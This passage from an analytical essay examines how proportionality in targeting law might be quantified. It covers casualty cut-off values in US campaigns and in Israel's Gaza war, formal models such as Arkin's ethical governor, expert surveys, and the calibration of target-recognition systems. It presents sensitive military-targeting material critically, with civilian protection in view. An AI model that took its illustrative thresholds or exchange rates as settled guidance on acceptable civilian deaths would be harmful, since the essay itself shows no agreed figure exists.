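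When no check is possible, the law seems to leave the choice open. An armed force could narrow it by capping the worst case. A cap on the worst conceivable outcome would prohibit almost every attack, since any missile might go astray and hit a crowd, so the cap needs a probability as well. Suppose the force prohibits any attack with more than a 5% chance of killing more than 20 civilians:

| Attack | Average deaths | Allowed under the cap? | Average deaths in the worst 5% of outcomes |
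|---|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths for certain | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| 10% chance of 50 | 5 | No | 50 |
| 4% chance of 125 | 5 | Yes | 100 |

The cap stops the attack that might kill fifty but allows one with a 4% chance of killing 125, because the limit is 5%. Limiting the average number of deaths over the worst 5% of outcomes avoids this problem, but it relies on estimates of rare events, which are usually the weakest estimates. Either limit is a policy choice. It can forbid an attack on a target important enough to justify the risk, and an attack within the limit may still be excessive.

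### Which harms count

Inconvenience alone does not count as harm under the rule, but it can lead to harm that does. Schmitt and Schauss would count foreseeable indirect effects, such as people freezing to death after a cyber attack cuts off a power grid in midwinter. The 2016 edition of the US *Law of War Manual* would exclude "remote" harms as too difficult to predict.

Suppose a strike on a power station is certain to kill two workers. It would also cut power to a nearby hospital, where ten patients on ventilators would die if the backup generator ran out of fuel before power returned. If there is a 50% chance of that, the strike's expected toll is seven deaths, five of them patients. An estimate that counted only the workers would put the toll at two. The 50% chance already accounts for the uncertainty about the patients, so that uncertainty is a poor reason to leave them out.

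The military advantage must also be "concrete and direct", which according to the British manual excludes a "pious hope" that an attack might help in the long term. Software is wrongly designed if it counts lower enemy morale six months after a strike but leaves out the hospital patients who will die that week.

Agreeing on which harms count does not settle how much weight each should get. Schmitt and Schauss ask how an electrical substation compares with several empty warehouses, and whether a victim's age or work as a health carer should matter. Most legal experts assume that every civilian life counts equally. Provost and Wijenayake argue that IHL requires giving children more weight, because its other rules give them special protection. They interviewed ten current or former members of five countries' armed forces, and none were indifferent to the presence of children.

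In one example, a drone has found a militant leader in a house with seven other people, six of whom turn out to be children at a birthday party. If every life counts the same, the harm of killing those seven is 7. If a child counts as five adults, a figure Reisner mentioned only as a question, the harm is 31. Using a program that only counts people means choosing to give a child the same weight as an adult.

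### Asking experts for a number

If no treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, experienced people may still have an intuitive sense of it. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in an experiment. The participants were 289 academic experts in law or moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

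The researchers checked whether the experts agreed, whether their answers responded to relevant facts, and how well they resisted bias. The answers responded to relevant facts, but the experts did not come reasonably close to agreeing on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Americans and non-Americans differed considerably, among both academics and officers, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than the American officers. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing quantity as a coefficient that would convert military value into a number of permitted deaths. The researchers had hoped the experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

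An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, had given a similar reason for optimism. It asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings, and their judgements also responded to facts that ought to matter. People can agree on the direction of an effect without agreeing on the level, as these invented answers show:

| | Deaths accepted to destroy a radio post | Deaths accepted to destroy a headquarters |
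|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 1 | 5 |
| Officer B | 4 | 20 |
| Officer C | 10 | 50 |
| Average | 5 | 25 |

All three officers accept five times as many deaths for the headquarters, and software could learn that ratio from them. But a system trained on the averages of their answers would approve attacks that A and B consider excessive and refuse some that C would carry out. Recruiting more officers would make the average more precise, but it would not make the average a more correct threshold.

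*In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by three of the researchers, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests applying virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses, to proportionality. This may help in training officers, but it doesn't give a programmer a value to enter. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, draws a more practical lesson from the same results. He would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards, because outsiders can examine both without knowing the right number.

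The experiment is weaker evidence against the rule itself. The law accepts that reasonable commanders can differ, so it can work without agreement on an exact figure. A questionnaire also leaves out the staff, lawyers and intelligence that a commander would normally consult. Judgements collected from an army in one war may also differ from those it would make in the next. Provost and Wijenayake observe that the war that began in October 2023 changed Israeli assessments of proportionality, including how much harm to children was acceptable.

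Language models also differ in how much civilian harm they accept. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models through simulated conflicts and recorded the expected civilian harm when they struck protected or dual-use sites. Expected harm was highest for Meta's LLaMA-3.1, both on average and in the worst strike of each simulation. It was lower for OpenAI's GPT-4o and generally lowest for Google's Gemini 2.5. The choice of model affected expected harm far more than the region of the conflict did. Newer models have replaced all three, but a force that builds its planning software on a commercial model may still adopt a tradeoff between civilian harm and military advantage that nobody chose.

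### Programming the judgement

Engineers have tried to write the judgement down explicitly instead. The best-known early attempt is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described in 2009. It is a software component between a robot's decision-making and its weapons. It blocks any lethal action that breaks a stored prohibition, or that no order requires. If an action survives, the governor turns to proportionality:

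1. It selects the most effective weapon for the target.
2. It tries every release position that would neutralise the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and calculates the "carnage" at the others.
3. It keeps the position with the least carnage.
4. If that is still too much, given the military necessity of the target, it moves to a less powerful weapon and starts again.
5. If no weapon is left, it does not fire.

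The value judgement is in step 4, where someone has to decide in advance how much harm each level of necessity justifies. The search also stops too early, because it accepts the first weapon that passes. The duty to minimise harm would require a smaller weapon if it would destroy the target just as surely and kill fewer people.

Arkin's recent work, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, shifts the judgement to a military lawyer. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes readiness scores for autonomous weapons. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means minimal legal compliance, and higher scores mean improvements on that. The lawyer defines what earns a 1, so the whole scale depends on the lawyer's opinion.

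Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, reduce proportionality to one line. An attack is legal if:

**incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ *p***

Suppose the truck scores 10 for advantage and the strike scores 5 for harm. The ratio is 0.5, so the attack is legal if the limit *p* is 0.6 and illegal if it is 0.4. But *p* is meaningful only relative to the scales used to score harm and advantage. If an analyst scores the truck at 20 instead, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the attack is legal under either limit.

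The same three researchers, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, added probability in a fuller version, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023). It multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products, leaving out results whose probability is not above a cut-off, *t*. The 10% chance of fifty deaths counts if *t* is 5%, but if *t* is 10% it is left out and the attack appears harmless.

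Their proportionality test contains an error as printed. It allows an attack if the advantage is *at most* *p* times a civilian score that rises as harm falls, so a more valuable target would be harder to justify attacking. To match the earlier ratio, the test should require the advantage multiplied by the civilian score to be at least 1/*p*.

Even the corrected test depends on how the civilian score falls as deaths rise, which the model doesn't specify. One simple choice is 1 ÷ (1 + deaths), which gives 1 when nobody dies. The attack certain to kill five people then scores about 0.17. The attack with a 10% chance of killing fifty, and otherwise nobody, scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 1/51), or about 0.90, so it would need less than a fifth of the military advantage that the first attack needs to pass. If the score instead fell by the same amount for every death, the two attacks would score equally.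 A programmer who picks a formula for convenience could therefore decide by accident how the test treats average and worst-case harm.

Zurek and colleagues recognise that the scoring is the most controversial part of their model. They suggest that designers could write formulas for the scores or train software on examples that people have labelled. The disagreement that Statman and colleagues found is a problem for the second method. Accuracy figures can also mislead. *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) reports high accuracy for models that evolve by trial and selection, but measures it against fixed rules written beforehand. High accuracy therefore means that the models reproduce those rules, whether or not the rules are right.

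One proposal does name an exchange rate. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, set the minimum ratio of military advantage to harm, *R*, at 15. They state that "no court has adopted R=15" and call their parameters illustrative. The ratio feeds into a minimum score for how well people control a cyber weapon:

**minimum score = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*)**

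Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and 0.3 is the weight the authors give to people's ability to override the weapon. With π at 0.85 and *R* at 15, the minimum is 0.875. It falls to 0.835 if *R* is 5 and rises to 0.889 if *R* is 50. The authors present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the exchange rate hardly affects the result. The formula includes no estimate of the deaths from a particular attack or of what the attack would achieve. A minimum of 15 for *R* is also far stricter in form than the law, which prohibits excessive harm but does not require the advantage to be a multiple of the harm.

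### What such models are good for

The case for these models is that they make assumptions visible and apply them consistently. A tired officer may accept five deaths in one attack and refuse two in a comparable attack without noticing, whereas a program with a fixed *p* gives the same result for the same inputs. Kwik and colleagues would use machine learning to interpret the battlefield but run the legal tests as explicit rules, so that a reviewer can see which test an attack passed and why. The reviewer can also rerun the decision with other values of *p*. If an attack passes at every value from 0.2 to 2, the experts' disagreement barely matters, but if it passes only above 1.9, the commander should know that before approving it.

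However, a model gives no weight to anything its designers left out. If nobody listed the village's only well, destroying it adds nothing to the calculated harm. Consistency also spreads errors, since a weight that is too low affects every attack in the campaign, while individual officers make different mistakes. Whoever sets *p* years earlier is also making a judgement about people and places they have never seen, although the law requires those who plan or decide the attack to make that judgement. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a research institute in The Hague, objects more generally to turning such judgements into numeric thresholds.

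The models are on firmer ground when they compare options for the same target, because some comparisons need no exchange rate. Suppose the software finds three ways to strike the truck:

| Option | Chance of destroying the rockets | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large missile now | 90% | 3 |
| Small missile now | 90% | 1 |
| Small missile later, on the open road | 80% | 0.1 |

The software can reject the large missile because the small one is equally likely to succeed and kills fewer people. Choosing between the other two means deciding whether a chance of success ten percentage points higher is worth 0.9 more expected deaths. The screen should show the commander both rows without ranking them.

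## Whether to fix a number in advance

An armed force can let each commander decide how many deaths a better chance of destroying the rockets is worth, or it can set the number in advance. Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide between a speed limit and a duty to drive reasonably, and legal theorists have long argued about when each works better.

### What the theory of rules and standards predicts

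In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why no rule settles every case. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. General words have a settled core and an unsettled edge, which Hart called open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they often don't decide what they want until a case forces them to. For example, they may not have considered whether quiet in the park matters more than children's fun until a child brings a toy car.

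"Taking a direct part in hostilities" has clear cases and borderline ones. A man firing a mortar is a clear case, while a man who brings the mortar crew lunch is closer to the borderline. Better sensors do not settle his status, because even if the software is 99% sure that he is carrying lunch, a lawyer must still decide whether that counts as direct participation. A probability threshold works only after someone has defined what the probability refers to. The Protocol sets no number for "excessive" because the states that negotiated it had not agreed how many deaths an attack on a headquarters could justify.

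In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Frederick Schauer looked at rules that are clear but cover the wrong cases. A restaurant that bans dogs so that customers can eat in peace turns away a well-behaved dog, but its rule doesn't exclude a bear. A limit of ten expected civilian deaths would have the same two faults. It would stop an attack expected to kill twelve civilians even if the attack would save a town, and it would allow an attack on one lookout that was expected to kill nine. Schauer still saw a use for such rules when the people who make them have reason to distrust the judgement of the people who apply them. An exhausted lieutenant, for example, may make worse decisions with discretion than with a crude limit.

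The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time someone applies it. If writing and testing a rule takes 1,000 hours and then cuts the time per case from two hours to six minutes, the rule saves time overall after about 530 cases. A rule is therefore worth writing only when cases are frequent and similar. An army may identify the same model of tank thousands of times in a war, which justifies the work of testing a threshold for it, but may attack a bridge like the one at Mostar only once. People can also learn in advance what a rule allows, which is less desirable in war because an enemy who knows that the limit is ten civilians can keep eleven around a headquarters.

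Law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that machines would make the choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, software would work out which conduct best serves it in each situation, and people would receive a simple command, or "micro-directive". A driver might see "47 km/h" on the dashboard, adjusted for rain and traffic. The crew watching the farmhouse might see "hold until the truck is 80 metres past the house".

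Road safety suits this method because it has plenty of crash records to learn from, although someone must still decide how much delay a life is worth. Targeting software can learn from test data how far fragments fly, but it has very little data on what counts as excessive, because courts have decided few cases and the experts in Statman's experiment disagreed. A command to hold or fire would look like a plain rule to the crew, but it would include a value judgement made by whoever set the goal.

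*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes a more modest use of numbers in its proposal for governing AI agents. It describes legal instruments that software would check before an agent acts. When two government agencies work together, a payment above a set amount could require approval from both. The amount determines how many approvals the payment needs, not whether it is proper.

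### Casualty cut-off values

A casualty cut-off value works much the same way. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and compare the estimate with the cut-off for that operation or kind of target. If the estimate is no higher than the cut-off, the strike commander may decide. If it is higher, the commander must ask someone more senior, up to the defense secretary or the president, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

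Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea of fixing a number in advance came from a strike that was called off on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car with four people around him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that they were civilians. The strike did not go ahead, and Omar escaped. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance. With a limit of six civilians, a commander who saw four possible civilians could tell the lawyers to stand down. This is one officer's recollection, some twenty years later, but by his account commanders wanted the number to permit strikes.

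The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30 expected civilian deaths per strike. In July 2003, Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved them all. In the campaign against the Islamic State, the limit for most targets was zero until the end of 2016, when the rules were relaxed. Gersten said that the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander and 30 when it was Osama bin Laden. When he needed to risk 14 or 15 deaths, he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, who agreed "100 times out of 100".

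A review that approves every request may be a formality, or it may discourage weak requests because an officer has to wake a general to make one. The approval rate is consistent with both explanations. The number of strikes that planners redesigned or dropped to stay under the cut-off would help distinguish them, but neither account gives it.

A trigger for higher approval is different from a legal limit. With a cut-off of ten, three invented strikes might come out like this:

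| Strike | Expected civilian deaths | Who decides | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookout asleep at home | 6 | Strike commander | Probably not, since six deaths seem excessive for one lookout |
| A headquarters directing an offensive | 14 | Higher command | Possibly |
| An arms store beside a workshop that empties at six o'clock | 4 | Strike commander | No, if waiting until six is feasible and costs nothing |

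In two of these cases, the cut-off leaves the decision on an unlawful strike to the strike commander, who must still apply the law. A cut-off can also be stricter than the law. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that the zero cut-off far exceeded what international law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

The Pentagon removed cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said it had not found them "either effective or useful", but gave no data. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, said the Pentagon never checked its forecasts against actual deaths, so nobody could trust the number that planners compared with the cut-off.

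A strike in Mosul in March 2017 illustrates his point. An American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. A cut-off gives no protection in such a case, because planners apply it to their estimate rather than to the actual number of people inside.

Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to fewer civilian deaths. The timing in Iraq fits, since the deadly fighting in west Mosul came after the rules were relaxed in late 2016. But the battle had also moved into a crowded city, which would have raised the death toll under any rule.

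### Israeli practice in Gaza

The fullest recent accounts of fixed numbers concern Israel's war in Gaza and rest largely on anonymous testimony. *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, draws on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. The reporters confirmed the content of the orders with officers who knew them.

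According to +972's sources, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of armed groups. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people it had selected and judged that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. After that, the sources said, officers could treat a selection almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each, to confirm that the target was a man. At its peak, Lavender's list held 37,000 people.

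The 90% figure has the problem Hart described. One source asked whether a former member of Hamas, or someone who helps it without pay, counts as an operative. Another said the training data included civil defence workers. A system can match the "operative" label 90% of the time and still select many people whom the law treats as civilians.

The threshold also reportedly changed. A senior officer said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The accuracy measured at the original threshold would then no longer apply. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants, so 2,000 are not. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants, so another 6,800 people are wrongly listed. The error rate for the whole list is now about 24%, although officers may still be quoting 10%.

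The number of civilian deaths that officers could accept changed as well. According to Kingsley, the Israeli military has four risk levels, with limits of 0, 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, about seven hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel, the high command made the highest level the standard one.

| Campaign | Target | Expected civilian deaths allowed without special permission |
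|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Planned air strikes | About 30 |
| Islamic State, until late 2016 | Most targets | 0 |
| Gaza, before October 2023 | Most targets | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Militants of any rank and many military sites | 20 |
| Gaza, from 5 November 2023 | Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | 10 |

The +972 sources gave limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for junior militants, and one said that the limit fell to five after a week and then rose again. Both investigations report that senior commanders sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. After one such strike, on Jabalia, *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (Lattimer, 2023) concluded that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was "multiples greater"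 than that of the United States against the Islamic State. A higher limit does not prove a breach, because the American limit of zero was a policy and the military advantage may differ. Still, 20 deaths for an ordinary fighter is hard to defend when American planners allowed 30 for bin Laden.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It told +972 that officers examine every target individually, including the expected military advantage and harm, and that it does not attack when the harm would be excessive. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement that the IDF does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives". Another statement, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules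 had changed after 7 October but said that it had consistently followed the law.

Kingsley's account of Lavender is closer to the military's, since both call it a database. But three officers told the Times that some units treated being listed in Lavender as confirmation that someone was a militant. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on a listing alone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

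The main legal dispute is about strikes below the limit. Formally, the figure of 20 determined who could approve a strike, as the American cut-offs did. But according to +972's sources, nobody weighed the value of killing a particular junior militant against the expected deaths. If that is right, the approval limit had replaced the proportionality assessment that the law requires.

A limit per strike also does not restrict the total, since a hundred strikes with 20 deaths each can kill 2,000 people. On 8 October, the high command allowed strikes that together endangered up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described this as a precautionary cap, but Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the targeting formulas, warned that officers might read it as a quota. The high command removed the daily limit two days later.

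The estimates were often weak too. Officers commonly assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they judged from phone use. In November 2023, a strike in Gaza City hit a house where 16 people had lived before the war. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering there at the time, and at least 42 of them died. The formula would have produced an estimate of only a few people, which is within any of the non-zero limits. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military’s Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) found that four Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

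### Does counting displace judgement?

Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar who wrote the HCSS note, regards cut-offs as part of a long shift in warfare from judgement to calculation. In her view, the shift began before AI, which makes it faster and larger. The evidence is better for some steps of her argument than for others.

During the Vietnam War, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores poorly reflected conditions in the villages because the inputs were subjective and people manipulated the data. The system measured progress and did not authorise strikes, so it offers little evidence about casualty limits and better evidence of what happens when superiors want good numbers. Five Israeli officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets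 each day.

Dorsey also argues that a permitted figure becomes an anchor, a starting number that pulls later judgements towards it. Psychologists have good evidence for this effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations member states were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a three suggested about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine suggested about eight.

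Neither experiment involved commanders or cut-offs, so Garlasco's testimony is more relevant. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2007 that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", because approval was needed only for 30 or more deaths. An armed force could test the effect directly by giving two groups of officers the same case, with a cut-off of five for one group and 20 for the other, and asking both how much harm would be excessive.

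The evidence that accepted harm drifts upwards is weaker. The American figure fell from 30 in 2003 to mostly zero against the Islamic State. Israel's leadership raised its figure in a single order because it believed the country faced an existential threat, and the figure later came down. Decisions at the top moved these numbers both up and down. Lavender's threshold is a better example of drift, if the report is accurate, because officers lowered it from day to day when they ran short of targets.

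Dorsey's strongest point is that a cut-off gives an officer no reason to take precautions that would reduce the harm further once the estimate is low enough. If the limit is 20 and a militant is at home with six relatives, the officer can approve the strike even if the militant will be alone in the street tomorrow. According to +972, the army often attacked suspected militants at home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs on junior ones to save expensive munitions. Kingsley reports that the order of 7 October also made small warning strikes on roofs optional, and they then became rare. Since the high command relaxed the precautions and raised the limit at the same time, the higher limit may not have caused the neglect of precautions.

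Software adds to the problem mainly by producing more cases. One person working full time could check 37,000 names in about five weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need more than eighteen years at an hour each. Kaplow's theory explains why an army with such a list wants a fixed number. It also implies that a rule for thousands of cases deserves more preparation than a rule for ten, yet the Israeli high command raised its standard limit within hours.

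### Is AI making the law more mechanical?

Tobias Vestner, a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects the use of numerical thresholds to spread whether or not lawyers approve. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024), he reasons that AI systems need precise parameters, so states that use them will have to specify what they mean by doubt, feasibility and excessive harm. He expects commanders to get used to those parameters and apply them even without the software, and allies who work together may adopt the same ones. The test would then move from what a commander reasonably believed towards a set level of statistical certainty.

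Vestner suggests, for example, that "no doubt" might mean 80% certainty that a target is military, and that the threshold could never be below 50%. A precaution might count as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing harm and also conflicted sharply with military needs.

The figure for doubt is workable because it applies to a claim that is either true or false. The figure for precautions works less well because it ignores how many people a precaution might save. A warning with a 15% chance of emptying a house of forty people saves six lives on average, while one with a 25% chance of saving a single person saves a quarter of a life on average. A 20% threshold would require the second warning but allow an attacker to skip the first.

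Vestner's argument has mixed support as a forecast. Programs for estimating harm already produce numbers, as he points out, and Zurek and colleagues have modelled the weighing itself. But the Pentagon dropped its cut-offs while it was adopting more AI. Software also does not always require anyone to specify a parameter. A model trained on officers' past decisions would learn some tradeoff between deaths and advantage without anyone writing it down.

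### Visible numbers and hidden ones

That possibility supports the best reply to Dorsey. Any system that sometimes recommends a strike and sometimes advises against it has a boundary between the two, even if nobody chose it. An auditor can find it by running the same case repeatedly and changing only the number of expected deaths. The auditor might find that the system recommends striking a rocket store at up to nine expected deaths, and a lookout at up to four. Once the auditor has found the limit of four, a lawyer can object to it. Commanders have boundaries too, but these are harder to find because nobody can show a commander the same case fifty times and expect fresh answers.

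This reply shows that a boundary exists, but not that it should be one number for every case. The boundary for the rocket store may depend on the hour, the weapon and the commander's other options. The 200-metre standard showed that writing a number down does not make it well founded, and if an army keeps its cut-off secret, only its own staff can see it.

Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who later ran Human Rights Watch's Washington office, defended cut-offs, telling Defense Daily that without them, or something similar, the military has no "forcing mechanism" for discussing what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. Gersten remembered cut-offs as a way to end such discussions. Both can be right about the same number, because an officer has to justify a strike above it to someone else but can cite the number and proceed with a strike below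 it.

An armed force could keep the benefit and reduce the danger by requiring a short written reason for every strike, including those under the cut-off, and having lawyers review a random sample of these reasons. If officers are writing "below limit" as the reason, the reviewers will know that the cut-off has replaced the legal test.

Numbers therefore suit some parts of the reasonable-commander standard much better than others:

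| Part of the standard | What suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability that the target is military | Fixed number | The doubt rule applies however valuable the target is |
| Certainty required above that minimum | Range | It depends on the time available, the danger and the sensors |
| Maximum age of the last look at the target and the people nearby | Fixed number | The same check recurs constantly, and an expired observation usually means only another look |
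| Expected civilian harm | Range | A single total can hide a small chance of many deaths |
| Expected deaths at which a more senior officer decides | Trigger for review | Setting it too low costs time, but the legal test still applies below it |
| Total expected harm over a day or a campaign | Trigger for review | Limits per strike do not restrict the total, and officers may treat a daily allowance as a quota |
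| Lowering a threshold during operations | Trigger for review | Earlier accuracy figures may no longer apply |
| Whether someone's conduct counts as taking part in hostilities | No number | The doubt is about what the words cover |
| Whether the attacker has taken enough precautions | No number | It depends on which alternatives exist and what they cost |
| Whether the expected harm is excessive | No number | No agreed exchange rate exists between lives and military advantage |

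## Checking that a system's probabilities can be relied on

A minimum probability protects civilians only if the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a system may propose a truck for attack only if it gives at least a 0.9 probability that the truck is carrying weapons, and it gives 0.92 for a truck beside a farmhouse. If only 60% of the trucks it rates at about 0.92 turn out to carry weapons, the force is attacking at 60% certainty, even though its rule requires at least 90%.

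### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated, as *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the term, if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, testers need trucks whose contents they already know. They group the trucks by the probability the system gave them, then count how many in each group carried weapons. These are invented results for 1,000 trucks:

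| Average stated probability | Trucks | Share that carried weapons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 55% | 0 points |
| 65% | 200 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 72% | 3 points |
| 85% | 200 | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots the first column against the third. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

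**ECE = Σ (trucks in group ÷ all trucks) × gap**

With a threshold of 0.9, the system acts only on the last group, where it is wrong about one truck in five, not the one in twenty its probabilities imply. The expected calibration error (ECE) looks tolerable at 5.6 percentage points because it averages over all the groups. An auditor should therefore ask for the calibration of the cases above the threshold as well as the average.

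A low ECE does not prove that a system is useful, either. If 60% of the trucks in the area carry weapons and the software gives every truck a 60% probability of carrying them, its ECE is zero, but the software cannot distinguish armed trucks from unarmed ones.

The average can also hide large errors on one kind of case. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which takes images and text, on 13,077 yes-or-no questions about what two people in a conversation both understood. In one version of the test, the ECE was 17 points overall, but 6 points when the right answer was yes and 48 when it was no. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because even a calibrated system looks overconfident on the cases where the likelier answer is wrong. Still, if "yes" meant "military", most of the confident mistakes made by a system with this pattern would be classifying civilians as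 military.

The way an operator asks for a probability also affects how reliable it is. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of getting a model to express its uncertainty about 500 artificial targets. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, but the quality of the probabilities varied much more. Asking for a score produced the fewest confident errors, and asking directly for a probability produced the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). A force that rewords the request should therefore test the calibration again.

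Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap* reports that training language models on human feedback, a common way to make them more helpful, makes their calibration worse. Developers can often correct this by rescaling the output. If trucks rated 95% likely to be carrying weapons have them only 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead. The correction is based on test data, so it may fail when conditions change.

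### Outside the conditions of the test

The best-known military example is from December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking at a slanting angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

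Neither a 75% threshold nor a correction based on the slanting images would have stopped those errors. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep working on such programs. He did not say how many images the testers used or how they measured confidence, so the figures are one officer's round numbers. They show that a very large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur, but not how common it is.

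Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that training fits a mathematical function to examples. The function is usually close to the truth where examples are dense, but far from any example it may be badly wrong and still give an answer, often with high confidence. Military developers have this problem more than most because photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to collect from every angle than photographs of pedestrians. Many developers fill the gaps with artificial images, but these help only with the conditions the developers thought to include.

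Newer models still make confident mistakes about what is in an image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers from vision-language models and found that when a model was confidently wrong, it had most often misperceived a detail or reported one that was not there. An enemy can cause such mistakes on purpose. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) found that deliberate alterations to images drastically reduced accuracy while the stated probabilities stayed high.

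As a practical safeguard, the software can withhold its probability whenever the sensor, angle, height or light differs from those in the tests. This would have detected the change of sensor in the Air Force test, but it would miss changes that nobody thought to check for, such as a new way of loading trucks.

### When fighters are rare

Calibration can fail even when every image looks exactly like those in the test, because fighters may be much rarer in the field. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. A force uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are fighters:

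| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilians | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 people the detector flags are fighters, or about 16%. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of civilians, but there are 99 civilians for every fighter. If half the people were fighters, as in many test sets, 95% of those flagged would be fighters. The share of fighters in the population is called the base rate, and the digging example in the discussion of group statistics also depended on it.

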